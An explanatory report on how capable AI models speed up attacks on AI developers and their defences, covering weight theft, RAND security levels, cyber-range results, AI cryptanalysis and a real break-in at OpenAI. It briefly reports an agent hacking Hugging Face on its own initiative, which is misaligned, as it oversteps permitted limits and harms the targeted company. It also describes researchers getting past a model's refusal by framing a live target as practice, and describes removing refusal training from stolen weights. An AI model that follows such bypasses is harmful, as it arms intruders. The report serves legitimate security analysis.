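# AI-assisted attacks on AI developers and the AI-assisted defence of their systems

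## What does an AI developer have to protect, and how do attackers get in?

An AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Training such a model takes a great deal of computing power, data and expertise, and produces a very large set of numbers, stored on disk, that an intruder could copy. Labs have always had commercial reasons to keep intruders out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), adds that future models might matter for national security, so a theft could harm people who had never dealt with the company.

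The models also affect how a break-in would go. A model that can write and debug software can find weak points in it, which helps intruders as well as the lab's security staff. This raises the questions of whether models capable of research speed up attacks on the labs that build them, and whether the labs can use those models to harden their systems faster than attackers improve.

### What a lab holds

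Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND singled them out because they are the product of everything else a lab pays for. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids those costs, and to run the stolen model needs only suitable chips and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

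Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer. When customers use a model on the lab's servers, the lab can filter requests, keep records and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. The copy keeps the refusals that the lab trained into the model, but they are easy to remove. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) described how his group at the nonprofit Palisade Research spent a few hundred dollars to strip the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. The lab also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

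Theft would also undo a common plan for making AI safe, in which strong models do alignment research under the lab's close supervision. Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, pointed out that systems able to do this research could also do research that makes AI more capable, or serve some strategic end. A careful lab can decide which work its models do and under what safeguards, but it loses that control once someone else can run a copy. Ladish also expected thieves to be less careful than the lab, because people willing to steal a model are likely to be in a race. That is a guess, but even if it is wrong, the lab's safeguards would not apply to the stolen copy.

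Research secrets are smaller than model weights and harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls them algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. A lab can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its insights are spread across source code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one. Because an insight can be only a few lines long, limiting how much data leaves the lab does little to protect it.

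An attacker may also want to tamper with a model rather than steal it. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, warned of sabotage aimed at the training data or the model itself, including covert sabotage that gradually degrades performance and is very hard to detect. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, classes both the theft and the malicious modification of a model's weights as critical safety incidents. Theft and tampering call for partly different defences. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft and excludes the poisoning of training data, so a lab could score well on RAND's scale and still be open to tampering.

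Attackers steal credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a system who is asking for access, to reach what they protect. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models. They could use Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had held back from general release, for about two weeks, according to a security blog's review of the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of discovering it. The damage was reversible because the contractors never reached the model weights and a company can cancel a key.

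### How a break-in proceeds

An AI lab has a large attack surface, meaning there are many points at which an outsider or insider could try to get in. Ladish's inventory includes developers' computers, email, shared documents, the machines that gather training data, the training clusters, the code repository and the services that customers use. All of these depend on software that other people wrote.

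Most break-ins go through the same stages, though an attacker may repeat some or skip others. The first stage is entry, often through a vulnerability, which is a mistake in software or its settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and an exploit chain combines several exploits to get further than one would.

The danger of a vulnerability depends a good deal on who knows about it. A vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't yet fixed is called a zero-day, and it exposes even fully updated machines. The patch gap is the time between the maker publishing a fix and that fix running on the systems that need it. Attackers reportedly exploited Heartbleed, a bug in software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, as a zero-day for months before its disclosure in 2014, and many systems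 remained vulnerable long after a fix existed. The patch gap can last for years. According to RAND, the intruders who broke into the password manager LastPass began by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

Many intruders don't need a zero-day. Lapsus$, a loose band of hackers whom Ladish described as not far from a group of teenagers, got into the chip maker Nvidia in 2022 without one, by tricking people. They stole source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees.

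Intruders who have just got in usually control one ordinary account or laptop, which has no access to anything valuable. They next gain wider permissions through a second vulnerability or a credential that someone left exposed, and use them to move from machine to machine towards the systems that hold the data they want. Finally, they copy the data out. This last stage is difficult with model weights, because the files run to terabytes and a transfer of that size takes time and shows up in network traffic.

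A lab can put an obstacle at each stage of an attack, and most of the ten controls listed in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report match a stage fairly closely. Hardware keys make it harder to trick employees into giving up a login, and employees' devices run only approved software. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, and users of the most powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon expires. Separating parts of the network makes it harder for an intruder to move between them, and limits on outgoing bandwidth slow the removal of large files. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has since cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

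RAND listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories. One category is running unauthorised code on a lab's machines; others include bribing staff, compromising a supplier and walking into the building. A model that is very good at finding bugs therefore helps an attacker much more with some of these routes than with others, and a model that fixes bugs also helps a defender much more with some than with others. RAND warned that money spent against one category does not make up for a gap in another.

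### RAND's five security levels

How secure a lab is depends on who is attacking it. RAND's report supplied the scale that most people in the field now use. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. The experts rated how feasible each of the 38 attack methods was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against, and each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

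| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Some of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more skilled hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Access to weights only through a narrow interface, two independent layers of security |
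| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 may involve the same attackers, but at SL5 they give the target higher priority. RAND estimated that the top states can run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, while they reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". Some of the equipment did not exist, and RAND expected labs to need help from the national security community.

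The scale summarises expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined top state. They also disagreed about how far to restrict access to the weights. Some wanted it cut to a few dozen people at most, and others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

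The scores also date from 2024, and RAND cautioned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. Each security level pairs a class of attacker with a list of measures. If AI gives a criminal group skills that only intelligence agencies had when the experts gave their scores, the SL3 measures will no longer stop the SL3 attacker, even at a lab that has implemented all of them.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026, now sets requirements for AI data centres at the top security level, SL5. It keeps RAND's definition of the attacker, including expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art".

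### Where the labs stand

Anthropic grades its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL), a different scale from RAND's SL. An ASL is a package of protections that a model's capabilities call for, whereas an SL is defined by the attacker a system can withstand. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). According to its February 2026 report, these are meant to protect weights against most attackers who do not work for a state, including criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies.

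The same report leaves out of scope states with capabilities such as new zero-day chains, as well as "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 includes insiders without that exception. On a strict reading, Anthropic claims somewhat less than SL3, because it leaves out the employees best placed to take the weights.

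Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a July 2027 target for a broad round of hardening. In it, the company says it hopes and expects to stay "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for any developer whose models could stand in for scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic does not commit to following that recommendation on its own, arguing that the overall risk also depends on what its competitors do.

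In August 2026 Anthropic went further, saying that no frontier developer, including itself, could withstand sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day chains, according to the security blog's review. Its admission about its own systems deserves more weight than its claim about its rivals, because it cannot inspect their defences.

Outside estimates are consistent with this, but the evidence is thin because they come from people with good contacts rather than from audits. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most labs were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about forty people from across the industry working towards SL5, estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced were perhaps starting on SL4, and some were much further behind. She noted that no lab stated its level publicly.

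More recent critics object to the standard the labs have set themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), praised the company's candour but called it unacceptable to leave state attackers out of scope while holding an unreleased model whose theft would be "extremely bad". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September 2026 that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing across the industry. He was discussing how companies should use the time gained by slowing development, and did not mention RAND's levels.

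Outsiders can't tell from the public version of the August report how close Anthropic is to SL3. The report lists ten controls on the company's model weights, but Anthropic has blacked out its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The redactions are reasonable, because publishing the weak points would help intruders.

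## Why does a model that can do research also help people break in?

Finding a bug in a program takes much the same work whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. AI developers train their models to write and debug software, follow mathematical arguments and run experiments because those abilities help sell products and speed up research, but an intruder can also use most of those abilities.

### Four skills with two uses

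Research and break-ins both usually start with reading unfamiliar code. Researchers who want to build on another group's method have to work out what its programs do, where the data comes from and what the programmers took for granted. Someone looking for a vulnerability reads for the same things, because many vulnerabilities are assumptions that fail once an outsider chooses the input. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which announced new models and access rules for security work, OpenAI describes how a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber studied the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model found that the browser skipped a safety check when converting certain values to whole numbers. OpenAI reported the flaw and Google fixed it. A programmer tracing the cause of a wrong number might have found the same missing check.

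Both jobs also depend on forming and testing hypotheses. When a training run goes worse than expected, a researcher guesses at a cause, picks an experiment whose result depends on whether the guess is right, and revises the guess afterwards. OpenAI describes vulnerability research similarly, saying that people form and test hypotheses, reproduce unexpected behaviour and work out whether a suspected flaw is exploitable in practice. The attacker's job is often easier, because an attempted exploit usually works or fails within seconds, whereas an idea about training may need days of computing and still produce a debatable result. If models do best where they can check their own work quickly, they may well be better at hacking than at research.

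A language model on its own only produces text. To use tools, it needs a harness, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. In research, the harness lets the model start experiments, search files and run a debugger. In an attack, the model can use the same debugger, as well as scan a network and try logins. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 American and Chinese models try to break into a live corporate network. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached the end unaided, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The model ranked 15th matched Mythos once Booz Allen gave it an attack harness. A developer that tests its model with a poor harness can therefore badly underestimate what an attacker could do with the model.

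Research and break-ins also both take persistence. Reproducing a published result can take hundreds of steps, and a break-in takes many too, from first entry to stealing the data. Small gains in reliability at each step can therefore make a large difference to the whole task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes 32 in a row with probability *p*³². At 95% per step that is about 19%, and at 99% it is about 72%. In a real attack an intruder can often retry a failed step, but the calculation helps explain why a general gain in reliability can look like a sudden jump in hacking ability. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, which had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said that it had needed less than a day for problems that earlier models had tried on and off for weeks without success.

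### Did Anthropic train Mythos Preview to hack?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model's security skills as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", as Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) reported. In one test, Anthropic had its models write exploits against the engine that runs website code in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

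*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Mythos Preview broadly outperformed Opus 4.6, which was only two months old. Anthropic also reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks in the model's system card, the document that sets out its tests. Improvement at most things at once, including security, fits the company's explanation but doesn't prove it, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Models also learn from huge amounts of public text, including plenty about attacks, so a model can learn a good deal about hacking without anyone setting out to teach it.

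The research group Epoch AI checked Anthropic's claims against about fifteen security benchmarks. It treated finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit for it as separate abilities, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. That ability also worried Anthropic's own testers most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the model could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine them into complete attack chains.

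If attack skills do come from general ability, they should improve at about the same pace as ordinary programming. Researchers have measured both.

### How long a task can models complete?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of self-contained security tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code or breaking into a web application. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, that the model would complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and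 write).

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. The newer estimate is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

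Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. AISI could no longer estimate how long a task these models could handle, or tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

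The comparison with programming comes from METR, a research nonprofit that measures time horizons on software engineering. From METR's results, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own 4.7. A separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested with ten security professionals, found that offensive skill had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Shared general abilities could explain the similar rates, but so could developers pushing hard on both skills at once.

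### Simulated break-ins

Tests of single tasks don't measure how well a model can join many steps together, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. According to The Decoder, a range called "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network, and the attack takes 32 steps across four sections and around 20 machines. The model starts inside the network without credentials and has to find vulnerabilities, steal logins and move from machine to machine.

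In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A later version became the first to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower". AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports results from the hardest so far, "Zero Energy".

American and British government testers also tried The Last Ones on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test was part of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, and TechInformed reported the score.

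| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempt succeeded |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run succeeded |

The first two ranges are easier to attack than a real company. AISI gave the models their initial access, so they skipped the stage at which many intruders fail. The networks were weakly protected, and nobody was defending them. In a real company, security staff may notice odd traffic, disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen login, so an intruder who trips an alarm on the first attempt may not get ten attempts, as the models did. AISI cautioned that its results did not show how these abilities would carry over to defended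 systems, and said it was working on adding active defences to its tests.

The results probably understate the danger from attackers who can pay for more computing. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models.

Zero Energy addresses part of the criticism. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a route through it, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), it simulates the network of a company producing sensitive commercial research, a description that would also fit an AI lab. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to review their risk assessments (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI ran the models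 with their safeguards switched off, so it measured their capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

### Cryptography

The overlap between research and attack is closest in cryptography, where a research result can itself be the attack. Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product is very difficult. A mathematician who finds an easy way to solve such a problem has also found a way to break the encryption that relies on it. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that nobody has proved that these problems are hard in the way cryptography needs. People trust them because no one has found an easy method.

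Some advances in code-breaking need no new mathematics. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on the difficulty of recovering two primes from their product, and researchers test it by factoring published challenge numbers. In 2020 a team factored one of these, the 829-bit RSA-250, using a known method (the number field sieve) and the open-source software CADO-NFS. Such progress comes from better engineering and more computing power, so an AI agent that could adapt the software to faster chips might factor larger numbers without a new idea. Old systems that still use 1024-bit RSA keys, which NIST has long advised against, are the most exposed.

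Other results did involve new mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Mythos Preview had found better attacks on two algorithms. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other applies to a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

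More serious findings followed. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the findings did not affect NIST's newer standards, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

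The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so correcting a line of code won't remove them, and organisations have to replace the algorithm wherever they use it. This is in effect a long patch gap, including for the labs that found the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

It is less clear how close the labs are to a practical attack. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. It also reports that the administration asked the labs to pause this work after they informed the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, and that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking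 work*, cites unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's pause began in October. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

The NSA is also considering tighter rules, according to the Reuters sources. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. Reuters noted that American attempts to control encryption in the 1990s failed.

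The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of the field, argued against slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) said that companies should be careful about how they disclose a dangerous discovery, but that this is different from not making it. She argued that people can trust a cipher only after many others have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article disclosed.

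The strength of this argument depends on how far behind the rivals are. If researchers elsewhere would find the same weaknesses within months, a pause mainly leaves defenders with less time. But if the discoveries need models and computing power that only a few American labs have, a rival's quickest way to get them may be theft, which a pause would prevent by leaving nothing to steal. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials fear China could steal such discoveries. The fear is reasonable, given Anthropic's admission in August that no frontier developer could withstand the most capable states. A mathematical weakness may also take only a few pages to write down, which makes it as hard to guard as the algorithmic insights that labs already struggle to protect.

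Cryptographers disagree about how much more AI will find. Matthew Green has argued that AI systems could vastly outperform people at breaking ciphers. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, was more optimistic, because cryptographers tend to build in far more strength than they think they need. Schneier wrote in October, before the labs made their findings public.

### Can safeguards separate the two uses?

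The overlap in skills may matter little if developers can train a model to help researchers and refuse intruders. OpenAI tested how often its models comply with advanced offensive requests, such as building an exploit chain or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for approved defenders ("Daybreak Blue") | 2.0% |
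| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved specialists ("Daybreak Red") | 95.0% |

On this evidence, safeguards work well for ordinary requests. However, the figures measure how often a model agrees to help, which is weak evidence of how good its help would be. GPT-5.6-Cyber is GPT-5.6 Sol with further training, partly to make it refuse less and partly to make it better at certain security tasks. The extra training had mixed effects on skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits and at judging how severe new ones were. Sol did better at an open-ended search for vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributed to its fuller reports, and at a harder exploit-writing test with a limit of 300 turns. Sol's result on the exploit-writing test shows that it has the ability to help, so the gap between 1.5% and 95% mostly reflects a limit on access to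 that ability.

Sol refused nearly everything in one evaluation but succeeded in writing exploits in another, which also suggests that its refusals depend on how a request looks. An attacker would try to make requests that Sol would refuse look like ones it accepts, for instance by splitting a job into innocent-looking parts.

Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters that screen requests, but removing them raised Sol's figure only from 1.5% to 2.0%. Sol still refused almost everything, so on these requests most of the resistance comes from the model's own training. That training protects the developer if a filter fails, but much less if someone steals the weights, because a thief can train the refusals away, as Ladish's group did with Llama 2. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's figure from 2% to 95% by training it further. A thief would have less data and skill, but the model would already have the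 abilities.

Refusals also hinder defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that its filters can block legitimate work, and security researchers had complained about GPT-5.5-Cyber's persistent refusals. A company testing its own live systems may run the same commands as an intruder. The only difference is permission, which the model usually can't see in the code. OpenAI has therefore turned to vetting customers, using identity checks, monitoring, legal undertakings and, for individual accounts, hardware security keys. It took a similar approach with its later Astra model, which it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, at first limiting the strongest abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such vetting works only if approved accounts are well protected, and contractors had already reached Mythos Preview with a key they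 should not have had.

A developer might let a model find vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. This would help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can often fix a flaw without a finished exploit. But a working exploit is often the best proof that a flaw is dangerous, and a maintainer with hundreds of reports needs to know which to fix first. An attacker could also take the model's description of a flaw and use another model to write the exploit.

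In cryptography, even that line is hard to draw, because a description of a weakness may be most of the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards on both their internal and commercial models to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A strict filter would also block mathematicians who want to test a cipher before anyone relies on it.

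All of these measures work only if the developer controls the model. After the government tests, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model that has completed The Last Ones, so anyone with suitable hardware can now run it and remove any refusals it came with.

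## Has anyone used AI to break into a leading AI developer?

Three security researchers broke into OpenAI in July 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, reached the company's internal code and told OpenAI how they had done it. Hostile groups have also used Claude against companies and governments, but no public report describes such a group using it to break into a leading AI developer.

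### From a public forum to OpenAI's code

The researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, work for Hacktron, a small firm in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), which they wrote under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, reports that they joined two critical vulnerabilities into one exploit chain.

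Hacktron started on July 23 with OpenAI's public help forum. Most of what a help forum holds is public, but visitors could sign in to this one with their OpenAI accounts. *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Hacktron therefore suspected a break-in there might open other OpenAI services.

The forum runs on Discourse, an open-source program. Discourse uses other software, including a component called libheif, to decode uploaded photos in the iPhone's default format. The forum's version of libheif had a memory flaw, so a specially made image could give an attacker control of the server.

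Cornelißen checked Hacktron's account against the official security notices and found that the flaw had been public, with a fix, since May 19, so it was not a zero-day. Discourse got its copy of libheif from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and Debian was still shipping vulnerable versions in July. The patch gap had therefore lasted at least 67 days when the researchers got in. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, a commentary on the case, says that the fix had existed for about a year before that without anyone marking it as a security matter. OpenAI relied on Discourse, which relied on Debian, which relied on the people who maintain libheif, and none of them treated an image decoder as part of the security of employees' accounts.

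Control of the forum would have been a fairly minor embarrassment without the second vulnerability, which was in OpenAI's own login system. It let the researchers open sessions in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as people who had signed in to the forum, including OpenAI employees. Those people did not have to click on anything. One of the employees had connected Codex to the company's private code repository. To prove they had access without reading any sensitive code, the researchers told that employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to a descriptive text file. They reported the flaws on July 25.

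The whole job took under 72 hours. According to Hacktron, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report. The Hacker News says OpenAI paid the team $6,500 on September 1. Discourse published its own fix on July 28. OpenAI has not publicly described the login flaw, so outsiders can't judge whether its other services had the same weakness.

### What the people did and what the model did

The Hacker News wrote that the researchers used Opus 5 to chain the two flaws together. Trent considers that kind of summary incomplete and gives the model a smaller part. By Trent's account, the work divided roughly like this:

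| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing OpenAI and its forum as the target | The researchers |
| Tracing how the forum handles uploaded images | The researchers |
| Building a test set-up | The researchers |
| Writing a working exploit for the image flaw | Opus 5, after Opus 4.8 had failed |
| Adapting the exploit to the forum's type of server | The researchers and Opus 5 |
| Finding the weakness in OpenAI's login system | The researchers |
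| Proposing a change to OpenAI's code | An employee's Codex, on the researchers' instructions |
| Deciding to stop, and reporting the flaws | The researchers |

The model did one of the hardest steps, which was turning a memory flaw into a reliable exploit. Trent says this used to take a specialist weeks. Far fewer competent security testers can do it than can notice that a forum shares a login with more valuable services. A team without such a specialist could have followed Hacktron's reasoning about the forum and still failed to break into it.

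Opus 5 did not decide on its own to attack OpenAI. This differs from a case that Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) reported in the same week, in which an agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face on its own initiative. Opus 5 sensibly refused to write exploits against live systems. The researchers got around the refusal by giving it a practice target of the kind used in hacking competitions. This worked because an exploit that works on a practice copy also works on the original.

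The division of labour doesn't show how much of the job a model could have done alone. Models have completed AISI's simulated break-ins from start to finish. Hacktron's researchers may have done some steps themselves because the model refused to, or because they wanted to control what happened next when breaking into a real company.

### Opus 4.8 failed and Opus 5 succeeded

The researchers first gave the image flaw to Claude Opus 4.8. Trent reports that the model wrote an exploit that worked with address space layout randomisation (ASLR) switched off, but in several sessions it could not write one that worked reliably against Discourse's real settings. With ASLR, the operating system moves a program's contents to random places in memory each time it starts. This makes memory flaws harder to exploit, because an exploit that guesses the wrong place usually crashes the program.

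Anthropic released Opus 5 on the evening of July 24. The researchers opened a new session, gave the model the same problem and had a working exploit in about three hours. It was written for a different type of processor from the one Discourse uses, so they adapted it. By the next morning it worked on their own test copy, and then on OpenAI's forum.

This is unusually clean evidence of what a new model adds. When hackers do better one year than the last, they have usually changed their tools, their targets and their own skills, so nobody can tell how much the model contributed. Here the people, the flaw and the target stayed the same, and the two attempts were at most two days apart. Opus 5 also costs as much to use as Opus 4.8, as Willison (2026) noted in *24th July 2026*.

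This is a single case, and the two models were not tested under the same conditions. By the time Opus 5 arrived, the researchers had built their test set-up and watched several attempts fail, so they may have described the problem better the second time. A proper experiment would run both models many times from the same starting point. Hacktron also sells AI security tools, so it benefits if people believe AI is powerful. These problems don't make the account implausible, and Anthropic's Firefox test found a similar jump between two other models.

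The step from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may also have been larger than most, so the next release might add less. Anthropic had rated Opus 4.8 only somewhat above its predecessor on security tasks, and well behind Mythos Preview. It described Opus 5 as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 in all areas, and found it comparable on many evaluations to the company's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

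Anthropic deliberately did not train Opus 5 to exploit vulnerabilities, according to Willison. It wrote the exploit anyway, which supports the view that skill at attack comes largely from general skill at programming. Anthropic reported the largest gains in coding, computer use and long tasks, and writing an exploit like this one requires skill in at least coding and long tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes a harmless task much like writing an exploit on a practice copy. An engineer at a trading firm used the model to build a data feed for a new exchange in one session, which earlier models could not do even with detailed plans. Opus 5 had no live feed to check its work against, so it built its own test program.

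Defenders had little warning. An exploit that works only with ASLR off is nearly useless against a real server, so anyone who had tested the forum with Opus 4.8 on July 23 could reasonably have called the flaw hard to exploit. That judgement would have been out of date two days later, although the forum had not changed. A company that ranks its unfixed flaws by how hard they are to exploit would need to redo the ranking whenever a stronger model comes out.

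### How close the researchers came to the weights

No source reports that the researchers reached model weights, or even the systems that hold them. The break-in is therefore weak evidence of which RAND security level OpenAI meets, because a lab with an insecure forum can still keep its weights behind separate defences.

Losing source code is still serious, because it holds many of a lab's algorithmic insights, and a thief can read it without the computing power needed to run a model. The researchers chose not to look, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they could have read. They could also propose changes to the code. Companies normally have a second person review a change before it takes effect, which would make sabotage harder than theft, but a reviewer is more likely to approve a malicious change from a trusted colleague's account than one from a stranger.

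The employee's AI agent made this last stage easy. A stolen forum login usually gives access only to a forum account, but a ChatGPT or Codex account may be connected to a person's code, email, files and workplace chat, so whoever takes it over may get those too. *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, makes this its main lesson for companies and recommends guarding agents' credentials almost as strictly as administrators' accounts. AI developers are probably more exposed to this risk than most companies, because their staff are likely to be among the heaviest users of such agents.

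Criminals have targeted these accounts. The Hacker News reported in June 2026 that a tool for using Codex remotely, with more than 29,000 downloads a week, had secretly sent its users' login tokens to an attacker for a month. Attackers reached some of OpenAI's internal code by another route in May, when malicious code hidden in a popular software package infected two employees' devices. OpenAI said the attackers took a limited number of credentials from repositories those employees could open. A newly written exploit is therefore only one way to reach a developer's internal code.

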